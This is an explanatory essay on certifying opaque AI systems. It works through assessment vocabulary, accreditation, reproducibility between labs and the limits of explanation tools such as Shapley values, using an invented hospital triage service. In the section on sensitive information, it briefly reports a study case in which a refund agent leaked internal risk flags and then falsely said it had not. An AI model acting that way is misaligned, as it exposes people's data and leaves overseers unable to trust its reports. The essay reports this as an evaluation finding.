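# Certifying AI systems that are hard to explain or handle sensitive information

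## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

In certification, an independent body examines a product, service or organisation against requirements set in advance and issues a certificate if the evidence is good enough. Buyers of boilers and medical devices have long relied on such checks, but they are newer for artificial intelligence. In *Certification of AI Systems* (2020), an announcement from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, the computer scientist Stefan Wrobel was still asking how to reliably verify a system that keeps learning in use.

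AI services can be hard to assess for two reasons. Often nobody, including the developer, can explain why the system produced a particular output. The material an assessor would most like to see, such as the training data or the model itself, may also be too sensitive to share.

Take an invented case. A hospital wants to buy a service that reads the notes nurses write when patients arrive and recommends whom a doctor should see first. A company, the provider, trained the underlying model on old notes from other hospitals and runs it on its own computers. The hospital's managers cannot judge the service themselves, so they would like a certificate, and they would like it to cover four matters:

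- Accuracy: patients whom the service places low on the list should rarely turn out to have needed urgent care.
- Fair treatment: two equally ill patients should get the same priority whatever their sex, age or ethnic background.
- No leaks: nothing in a patient's notes should reach a person with no right to see it. That includes the earlier patients whose notes went into the training.
- Stability after updates: what the assessor found in March should still hold after the provider changes the model in June.

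Put like that, none of the four is ready for an assessor. "Rarely" is not a number, and "equally ill" hides a medical argument.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

The common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". The requirement may be detailed (a miss rate below 2% on a defined group of patients) or general (clinically sound ranking), and the thing under assessment may be a product, a service, a data set, a person, an organisation or a claim. An assessment may also show that the requirement is not fulfilled.

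In this vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. For the hospital, a laboratory might run 5,000 old notes through the service and count the urgent cases it ranked low. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it conforms to the requirements. When a requirement is general, that decision depends on professional judgement. For example, an experienced emergency doctor might read a sample of the rankings and decide whether they are defensible. In an audit, the assessor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the requirements are met. An auditor at the provider's offices would ask for a record of every change to the model and who approved it.

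Certification is based on evidence already gathered through tests, inspections and audits. Someone reviews that evidence and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met, and a body then issues a statement. ISO/IEC call issuing the statement "attestation" and reserve "certification" for attestation by an independent body. The statement has a scope, so a certificate for adult patients does not cover children. It conveys assurance, which "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". To keep the statement valid, the certifier repeats some of the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the system no longer meets the requirements.

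ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verification applies to claims about things that have already happened, and confirms that they are true. Validation can apply to claims about an intended future use, and confirms only that they are plausible. "The service missed 1% of urgent cases at three hospitals last year" is a claim to be verified. The claim the hospital would pay for, "It will do as well here," is one to be validated.

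### Who assesses, and who checks the assessors

Anyone can assess an AI system, and assessments are classified by the assessor's interest in the result. A first-party assessment is the provider's own, even if a consultant carries it out under the provider's control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as the hospital; ISO/IEC also includes regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A provider's statement about its own system is called a declaration, and only a statement from an independent body is a certificate. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies in 2024, with independent assessors making up a relatively small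 part of it.

Certifiers need rules to keep them independent, because the people who know enough to assess an AI company also know enough to advise one. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), bars certifiers from consulting for their certification clients on the management of AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even if these are called "inspections". Certifiers may point out that something could be better, but may not recommend a specific fix.

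The hospital is no better able to judge the certifier than the software. Accreditation addresses this by having another independent body attest that the certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's decisions across borders. The two international organisations that ran these arrangements, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, merged on 1 January 2026 as Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026). UKAS, the British accreditation body, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. This recognition supports confidence in the assessor, but the accreditation body does not itself examine the triage service, and a well-run laboratory will consistently apply the agreed test even if that test is poor.

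### Certifying the organisation or the product

A provider could show the hospital two different kinds of certificate. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The standard behind it is ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* lists leadership, risk management, operational controls and continual improvement among its subjects. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. A product certificate covers a particular system. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, counts a service as a product, so the triage service could have a product certificate.

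The difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product is easy to miss in a sales brochure. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can establish that the provider sets accuracy targets, monitors them and acts when the service falls short. But the resulting certificate includes no miss rate, so it doesn't show a hospital that the service triages patients well. ISO/IEC do, however, allow a product certifier to reuse a management-system certificate to avoid repeating work.

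Product certification draws on several activities. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, assign audits to the organisation; inspection and laboratory testing to the data sets, software and hardware; and inspection, laboratory testing and validation to the model. Certification covers the whole system and is followed by surveillance. They think this framework needs no new top-level standards for AI. However, they concede that there is no agreed scientific basis for presuming conformity for complex models such as deep neural networks, and they conclude that management-system certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for such models. They reason that a well-managed provider at least monitors the model's operating conditions and keeps some control over its inputs and outputs.

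That is a fair description of the situation when they wrote, but it is weaker as an argument. It shows that certifiers know how to assess organisations and do not yet know how to assess complex models. It does not follow that assessing the organisation is enough for a hospital worried about how a system ranks patients.

### Measurands and reproducible methods

Kuch and Kirmes find that measurands are missing, for instance for bias in a data set or the robustness of a model, as are the thresholds that separate a pass from a fail. A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and defining one precisely was a problem before AI. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on chip manufacturing, gives the example of the width of a line on a chip, which could mean the width at the top, at the bottom, or some average. Different instruments can measure different quantities under the same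 name, and a loose definition "admits a range of correct values".

The hospital's miss rate has this problem. An urgent case could mean one that a senior doctor judged urgent on arrival, or one that ended in intensive care within a day. Two laboratories could choose different definitions, both measure correctly, and report miss rates that differ by a factor of three. Fair treatment is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what it is. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups hardware measurement with physics and suggests that measuring AI behaviour may have more in common with psychological testing. If so, an assessor has to argue that the test measures the intended concept.

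The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, gives practical guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run any tests, and state what they leave out. It also recommends that they record the model version, the provider, the exact test code and all settings, and report the uncertainty of the result.

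The point of all this record-keeping is that a second laboratory should be able to get the same answer. Statisticians have a measure for how far it does. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical AI, gives the reproducibility variance as

$$S_R^2 = \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{i=1}^{p}(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2 + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)S_r^2$$

where $p$ laboratories each take $n$ measurements, $\bar{y}_i$ is the average in laboratory $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average over all of them, and $S_r^2$ is the repeatability variance, the scatter a single laboratory sees when it repeats its own measurement. The sum captures how far the laboratories' averages lie apart. Those averages already contain a share $1/n$ of the ordinary scatter, which is why the last term adds only the remainder.

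A joint exercise by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes gives a sense of the size of the problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models working as agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. Both institutes used the same twelve scenarios, criteria and judge (a fourth model), and ran each scenario ten times per model, but each built its own testing software. On the six scenarios of the Singapore set, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of the Singaporean runs and 35.0% of the Korean ones. If each run is scored as a pass or a fail, the first term of the formula is about 0.027, whereas run-to-run chance alone would give about 0.004.

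Nearly all of that gap came from correctness, since the same model was fully safe in 100% of runs at one institute and 98.3% at the other. By share of fully correct runs, it ranked first of the three models in Singapore and last in Korea. The study's other five comparisons of this kind each differ by less than five percentage points, so the two institutes mostly agreed. That agreement gives an assessor only limited reassurance, because a certificate rests on one laboratory's figure for one system, and the laboratory can't tell from its own results whether another would have got a substantially different figure.

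### Three sources of opacity

People call an AI system opaque for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes the provider keeps the model, the data or the system's instructions secret, which can be resolved by disclosing them under a confidentiality agreement. In other cases, the viewer lacks the training to understand what is disclosed. The hospital's managers could have the complete program and still not understand it, but they could hire a software engineer, who might follow it in an afternoon.

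Complexity remains an obstacle even with full access and expertise. Nobody writes the rules of a learned model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until the outputs fit the examples, and the result contains no written rule such as "chest pain in a 60-year-old man is urgent." An expert with every parameter can recompute any ranking exactly and still be unable to give a reason for it that a doctor could check. In the strict sense, a system is opaque if nobody can trace its outputs to such reasons, even with full access.

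Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by trade secrecy. The two differ in law but have similar effects, since both leave the people affected without reasons. That seems right from a patient's point of view, but the difference matters to an assessor, because a contract or court order can lift secrecy but can't simplify a neural network. An assessor therefore has reason to ask a provider that cites complexity whether the real obstacle is its reluctance to show anyone the model.

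### Four kinds of sensitive information

"Sensitive" also covers several kinds of information, which belong to different people. One kind is the data the model learned from, which for the triage service is the notes of earlier patients at other hospitals. Those patients may never have heard of the provider, and traces of their records can persist in the model's parameters.

The service also handles information while in use, such as the notes of this morning's patients, and it can mishandle them even when no one is attacking it. In one scenario that Baek and colleagues ran, an agent handling a shop refund wrote in its reasoning that it should not share internal risk flags with the customer, then shared them and reported that it had not. Across the study, agents often completed a task while mishandling the data, so a good accuracy score is not evidence that the hospital's notes are safe.

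The provider has its own secrets, including the model's parameters, the training methods and the instructions it gives the model. A competitor or someone looking for weaknesses in the system could benefit from knowing them.

Finally, the assessor keeps the test questions secret. A model that was trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on unseen cases, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. The model and the questions have to be on the same computer for the test to run, but the provider does not want to send its model to the assessor, and the assessor does not want to send the questions to the provider.

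### Levels of access

An assessor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the system's parameters and internal computations. Some forms of access fall in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave each possible answer.

These terms cause confusion because many writers also use "black box" to describe a type of system. Kuch and Kirmes, for example, call a deep neural network a black-box system and a system built from explicit knowledge a white-box one. But how much access someone has to a system is independent of how opaque the system is. If a web page runs on a short list of hand-written rules, an outsider has only black-box access to them, even though the rules are easy to understand. A neural network whose parameters anyone can download offers white-box access but is still opaque.

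Access also depends on who operates the system during the test. If the provider runs the triage service on its own machines, the assessor has to trust that the version under test is the version on sale. The International Network warns that changes on the provider's side can alter a model's behaviour in ways that do not show in overall scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three joint testing exercises by the network's institutes. In 29 records, each covering one institute's part in an exercise, it notes separately who designed the tests, whether and how the institute ran the models, and what access it had. This separation is sensible because an institute can be formally independent of the provider and still see only what the provider's servers return.

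Even white-box access usually covers only the model, but the hospital is also buying the software that fetches the notes, the instructions given to the model, and the screen on which a nurse reads the ranking. According to the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators agree that they should assess whole systems like this one but have not yet agreed on how to do it.

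## Why does it matter to an assessor that a system cannot be explained?

An assessor can check only a small part of what a system will do, such as how it handles a sample of the notes a nurse might write. A certificate is therefore useful only if there are reasons to expect the same results in untested cases. For conventional software, many of those reasons come from assumptions about how people write programs. These assumptions are so familiar that developers seldom record them, but they do not hold for a model that learned its behaviour from examples.

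### From requirement to code

Suppose the hospital requires that any pregnant patient with a severe headache and high blood pressure goes to the top of the list, since these can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. In a conventional program, a developer writes this as a rule, and an assessor can find the few lines of code that carry it out. The assessor learns more from reading those lines than from testing, because the rule covers every such patient, including those nobody thought to test. The assessor can also work backwards from each line to the requirement it serves, and so find functions that nobody asked for.

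The trained model has no such lines. Its developers can link the requirement to training notes about pregnant patients and to test cases, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they usually cannot link it to the elements of the model that meet it. They can show that the model handles particular examples correctly, but not that it handles every case correctly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes aviation guidance that similarly describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The main obstacle would remain even without randomness, because a model can give the same output for the same note every time and still contain nothing that an assessor would recognise as the pre-eclampsia rule.

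Working backwards from the code to find unintended behaviour also fails. Testers of conventional software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested code may do something unintended. In a neural network, nearly every input passes through the same arithmetic, so high coverage means very little. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a case in which a single random input achieved 100% coverage.

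Engineers miss this traceability most when something goes wrong. Seven of the 19 participants in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, brought up traceability. Interviewees said that when a system misses a performance target, the mixture of learned models and ordinary code makes the source of the problem hard to find.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for neural-network equivalents of code and detailed requirements, so that developers would have something to link. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes only a record of the model's architecture, settings and parameters, and of the data set used for certification. An assessor can use this record to rebuild the model and repeat the tests. That would help the hospital establish that the model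 on sale is the one that passed, but it would not help anyone predict what the model will do with a pregnant patient whose note reads "head splitting since breakfast".

### One case standing for many

Testers usually divide the possible inputs into classes and try one or a few from each. They assume that the program behaves uniformly within each class, which *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states formally as the uniformity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, a program can pass every chosen test and still be wrong. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of car brakes. A tester who treats speeds from 30 to 80 km/h as one class assumes that the result of a test at 35 km/h also holds at 72 km/h.

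In triage, an obvious class is the same patient described in different words. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on more than 6,000 clinical scenarios, many of them rewritten versions of the same case. The researchers excluded cases where gender was medically relevant. Some rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the wording more colourful or more anxious. The models had to decide whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three doctors on the original version counted as the correct answer.

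On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. When the cases were reworded in more colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority answer had stayed the same. On these cases, averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, and that of DeepSeek-R1-32B, the least stable model, fell by 14.2. The doctors' own accuracy barely changed, but that is partly because the cases were selected for their stable majority answers. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more stable. An assessor would have to test for that, and the uniformity hypothesis was meant to make such tests unnecessary.

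Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a weaker assumption for learned models, that every case in a class has the same probability of failure. The tester then needs many cases per class. They calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, requires 9,326 tests for a single class, with at most 513 failures.

Even the weaker version depends on sorting the inputs into the right classes. Suppose the triage model fails on 3% of calmly worded notes and 12% of agitated ones. An assessor who puts both in one class could find any failure rate between 3% and 12%, depending on how many agitated notes are in the sample. To choose the right classes, the assessor would have to know which differences between notes the model responds to, and nobody can read that from its parameters.

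### Errors without a programmer

The competent programmer hypothesis is that most programmers write code that is correct or nearly so, so their errors are mostly small slips. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tried to recreate real bugs by chaining small changes to code. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, although the usual set of small changes lacks some important kinds.

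Such slips are fairly easy to test for. If a programmer writes "over 65" where the requirement was "65 and over", the program will mishandle every 65-year-old and nobody else. An assessor who knows that people make this mistake will test the program with patients aged 64, 65 and 66.

It is unclear who or what counts as the programmer of a learned model. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, suggest that it is the training procedure, which adjusts the model until it fits the examples well enough. They also find that "close to correct" has no clear meaning for such a model. Developers avoid a perfect fit to the training data because it is a sign that the model has memorised the examples, and even a perfect score on new data would not guarantee that the model does what people intended.

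The faults can also lie in places where no reviewer would look. For example, staff at the hospitals that supplied the training notes might have written less about patients who needed an interpreter, and the model might have learned that a short note means a mild complaint. The service would then send these patients to the bottom of the list even if every note was accurate and the training program had no mistakes, and the errors would look random to a nurse who noticed them.

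### What certification experts think of explanation tools

Both hypotheses came up in interviews that Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) report in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Between January and March 2024, they interviewed 15 experts with knowledge of both certification and explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops tools for explaining models. They wanted to know whether these tools could compensate for a model's opacity. The tools try to show what a model responds to, for instance by marking the words in a nurse's note that counted most towards the ranking.

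Some experts expected the tools to make little difference to certification. They thought that performance thresholds could suffice, or that explanations of complex applications would never be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used the tools successfully, wanted them included because certification is meant to prevent harmful defects and the tools had found some, including bias in one interviewee's text application and errors in another's image application. But even supporters often described the tools as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly everyone agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or not without user studies, which leaves a certifier with no obvious pass mark.

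In the study's summary table, the expected impact of the tools is low for three interviewees, low to medium for three, medium for eight and medium to high for one. All five active XAI researchers are at medium or above, while six of the other ten interviewees are below medium. The XAI researchers may know the tools better or be more attached to them, but with 15 interviewees the difference could also be chance.

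Two interviewees warned that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence, from explanation tools or elsewhere, fits the requirements of the standard, but have no process for checking whether it is correct. Suppose that a standard requires the triage provider to show that its model relies on medically relevant information. The provider runs an explanation tool and submits a report in which symptoms carry most of the weight. The certifier accepts the report because it has the right form. If the tool was wrong, the provider has submitted false evidence in good faith. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for that: the manufacturer, who can hardly guarantee the output of present tools, or the certifier, who would need considerable expertise to examine how the evidence was produced.

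The warning fits document review much better than it fits certification as a whole, since a testing laboratory produces its own measurements. But regulators rely on document review. Kuch and Kirmes describe the independent assessment in the EU's AI Act as an audit of the provider's quality management plus a check of whether the technical documentation covers all the requirements.

The sample was small. All the interviewees came from or permanently lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. The study suggests that more interviews would have added little because opinions converged, but people who already know one another's work may agree more than the profession as a whole.

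### Assessing the organisation instead

Kuch and Kirmes argue that an assessor can examine a rule-based system with some certainty but has to assess a complex model indirectly, through the provider's management system and continued monitoring. They therefore call management-system certificates the only "trust anchor" for such models.

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. For example, they find no measurand for bias in a data set, even though anyone with access can read the data. The gap is a lack of agreement on what counts as bias and how much is acceptable, and a certifier would need that agreement just as much for a triage rule ten lines long.

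An assessor can still measure an opaque model's performance directly. The test that Wiesbrock and Großmann designed requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings, and its result is direct evidence of how often the model fails on a defined mix of cases. But nobody can show directly that the result extends to cases outside that mix. Kuch and Kirmes themselves say that procedures for certifying AI products are largely in place, which is hard to reconcile with a single trust anchor that is not a product certificate.

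The value of a management-system certificate also depends on whether the quantities being monitored are well defined. If nobody has settled what counts as an urgent case, an auditor can confirm that the provider tracks its triage model's miss rate every week, but not that the rate means what the hospital thinks it means. The case for management systems is stronger when conditions change over time. A provider that monitors its model's inputs might notice that nurses adopted a new template in May, which a test in March could not detect. This is a good reason to want the management system as well as the test.

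### Would a simpler model do?

An assessor might also ask why the model has to be opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can follow, such as short lists of rules. An assessor could read such a model and regain much of the traceability lost with neural networks. If developers instead add an explanation tool to an opaque model, there are two models to troubleshoot.

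Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that simple models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from models the team could interpret, because these helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions.

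Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, is just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

Later comparisons support Rudin on some data and not on others. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven data sets, scoring accuracy from 0 to 1. The better of two standard interpretable methods scores 0.015 below the best opaque one on one data set and 0.19 below it on another, although the paper's own interpretable network closes nearly all of the larger gap. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), an opaque model best predicted which hospital patients would fall, but an interpretable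 one still improved substantially on the tool in use.

These comparisons all use data in tables. The triage service reads free text, where Rudin's claim is harder to apply. The provider could ask nurses to enter pulse, temperature and main symptom in separate fields and then build a points score from them. An assessor can reasonably ask to see how that score compares with the opaque model. If the score misses no more urgent cases, the argument for the opaque model is weak, but if it misses many more, requiring the score would harm patients.

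### Evidence without a mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London defends using the more accurate model in that situation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward reliance on opaque systems, but treats London's argument as the best objection to its position. London holds that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results, and that preferring a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine has also had persuasive theories that were wrong. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a mistaken theory about how the disease recurs, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

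Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, and no trend over time. One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed thought that certification might have to move toward London's position and approve AI in traffic, for instance, if it is likely to reduce injuries.

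As with a drug, if patients at ten hospitals do better with the triage service than without it, the service helped there, whether or not anyone can explain its rankings. Doctors already ask whether a patient resembles the people in a drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors can ask the same about the people in a model's training data, if the developer describes that data. They add that an explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, because a wrong answer can come with an explanation that looks rational.

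The comparison starts to fail when a model is updated. A lithium tablet made in June is chemically the same as one made in March, but a retrained model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody intended. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, even the order of the training examples can affect the result. Panichella and Liem liken revising a learned model to having independent teams write the program again from scratch. A trial of a model trained in March is therefore weak evidence about the version retrained in June.

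A system's inputs can also change. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They argue that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its data, which open development practices would reveal, and they are right that explaining the model would not have improved the lighting. The case still weakens the analogy with drugs, because doctors generally expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to their own clinic, and a hospital cannot assume the same of software that depends on how its nurses write.

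A model's errors are also correlated, because it repeats the same misjudgement everywhere it is in use. A doctor who misjudges one kind of patient does so at one hospital, where a colleague may notice. If a model missed every urgent case in a group that makes up one in 500 urgent patients, the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which a trial could easily overlook. It can be hard to know which patients to check, because those the model fails may have nothing in common except a turn of phrase. Drugs can harm particular groups too, but pharmacologists have a good idea of where to look, such as among patients who are pregnant or have kidney disease.

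An explanation can help an assessor by suggesting where to look for problems. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care and few of them died. Using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous, but a test of predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A doctor who could see that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would have questioned it at once. Without any explanation, an assessor can still vouch for a fixed version of a system, but only for the task and the kind of patients in the trial. Extending that assurance to new versions, hospitals or uses requires either new tests or an understanding of the model that nobody yet has.

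Human supervision can partly make up for the lack of an explanation. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an officer who prevents the harm after checking the footage and seeing no weapon. In triage, such supervision mainly protects patients whom the system ranks too high, because a doctor soon sees that they are not seriously ill. A patient wrongly ranked low may wait for hours before anyone looks.

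Triage also differs from a drug because moving one patient up the list moves others down. *“Just” accuracy?* replies to London on this point, arguing that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explanations as well as accuracy. A low miss rate may justify the hospital's decision to buy the service, but it doesn't explain why three other people went ahead of a particular patient.

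## Can explanations of a model be used as evidence?

The triage provider may offer explanations from a tool that marks which words in a nurse's note counted most towards the ranking. These are post-hoc explanations, because the tool works on the finished model. The provider would like the certifier to accept many of them as evidence for a claim, such as that the service ignores patients' ethnic background. Whether they support the claim depends on what their numbers measure and who produced the explanations.

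### Sharing out a prediction

Most such tools perform feature attribution. A feature is a single input to the model, such as the patient's age or one word of the note, and the method gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) call explanations of single decisions local. They think a global explanation, of how the model decides in general, may be more suitable when the safety of a whole product is at stake. A patient who has waited four hours may want a local explanation. The assessor of a triage service has to judge the safety of the whole product, but the usual tools produce local explanations.

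Many of these tools use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $T$ runs over every group of them that leaves out $i$ (including the empty group), $|T|$ is the size of the group, and $v(T)$ is the prediction when only the features in $T$ are known. The bracket is the amount by which the prediction changes when $i$ joins the group. If the features arrive one at a time, there are $n!$ possible orders, and the fraction is the share of them in which exactly the group $T$ comes before $i$. The sum is therefore an average over all the orders. The shares of all the features add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

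A model cannot run on half its inputs, however, so the tool has to fill in the unknown features to calculate $v(T)$. The conditional version averages over the values those features take among patients who match on the known ones. The interventional version, also called marginal, averages over their values among all patients, whatever the known features are:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\mid X_T=x_T\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

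Here $f$ is the model, $x_T$ are this patient's known values and $X_{\bar T}$ are the features to fill in.

### Did the model use a protected characteristic?

The choice between the two versions can reverse the answer to a question about discrimination. Suppose A records whether a patient belongs to an ethnic minority and B records whether the patient lives in a certain district. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in this town they are always equal. The model outputs B and ignores A. For a patient with both equal to 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between A and B.

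| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With two features, the formula for A reduces to

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(A,B)-v(B)\bigr]$$

The conditional version gives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The interventional version gives ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Both methods are accepted, but ethnic background accounts for half of the difference under the first and none of it under the second.

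Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use essentially this example to argue for the interventional version. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, in the narrow sense that changing an input can change the output. To find A's effect, one sets A by hand and lets B vary as it normally would. The conditional version uses A as information about B and then credits A with B's effect, so a feature can get a share of the credit even though the model ignores it. Others defend the conditional version. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that there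 are still many versions of Shapley values, because methods differ in how they use the model and the data.

Suppose a second model outputs A and ignores B. It agrees with the first model on every real patient. The conditional version gives both models the same explanation, 0.25 for each feature, so it cannot distinguish a model that uses ethnic background from one that uses only the district. The interventional version can distinguish them, but only by running the models on patients whose A and B differ, and this town has none. An assessor who can run the model could do the same without any formula, by changing A, keeping B fixed and checking whether the output changes.

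The interventional answer is therefore correct about whether the program reads this field. It would still be a poor basis for a fairness certificate, because the first model gives every minority patient a 1 and everyone else a 0.

A standard that asked for "the Shapley value" of ethnic background would not specify exactly what to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, proposes a checklist for reporting the mathematical choices behind an attribution, such as how the method represents an absent feature and which baseline it compares the patient with. A completed checklist would help a second laboratory reproduce the number, but someone would still have to decide which number the standard requires.

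### When explanations disagree

Shapley values are only one family of attributions. LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of the complex one near a single input. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were bothered when explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different order, or showed a feature counting for a loan in one explanation and against it in another.

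The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. The results for text are the most relevant to triage. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest and calculated the share that two methods put in the same position. It was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The results for images were mixed. Two methods that scored the same patches of a picture ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

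In 86% of the responses to an online study, practitioners either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Fresz and Dubovitskaya's team, writing two years later about the needs of European law, also found no established procedure. They think agreement between methods can be a sign that an explanation is correct, but current methods mostly do not guarantee correctness.

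Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two Shapley values for ethnic background are correct answers to different questions. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how methods divide up an effect that several features produce together and how they treat correlated features. It proposes splitting the possible inputs into regions where these two factors have little effect, so that the methods agree within each region. That could make an assessor's report more consistent, but agreement on each feature's share would not be enough to show how the model will behave.

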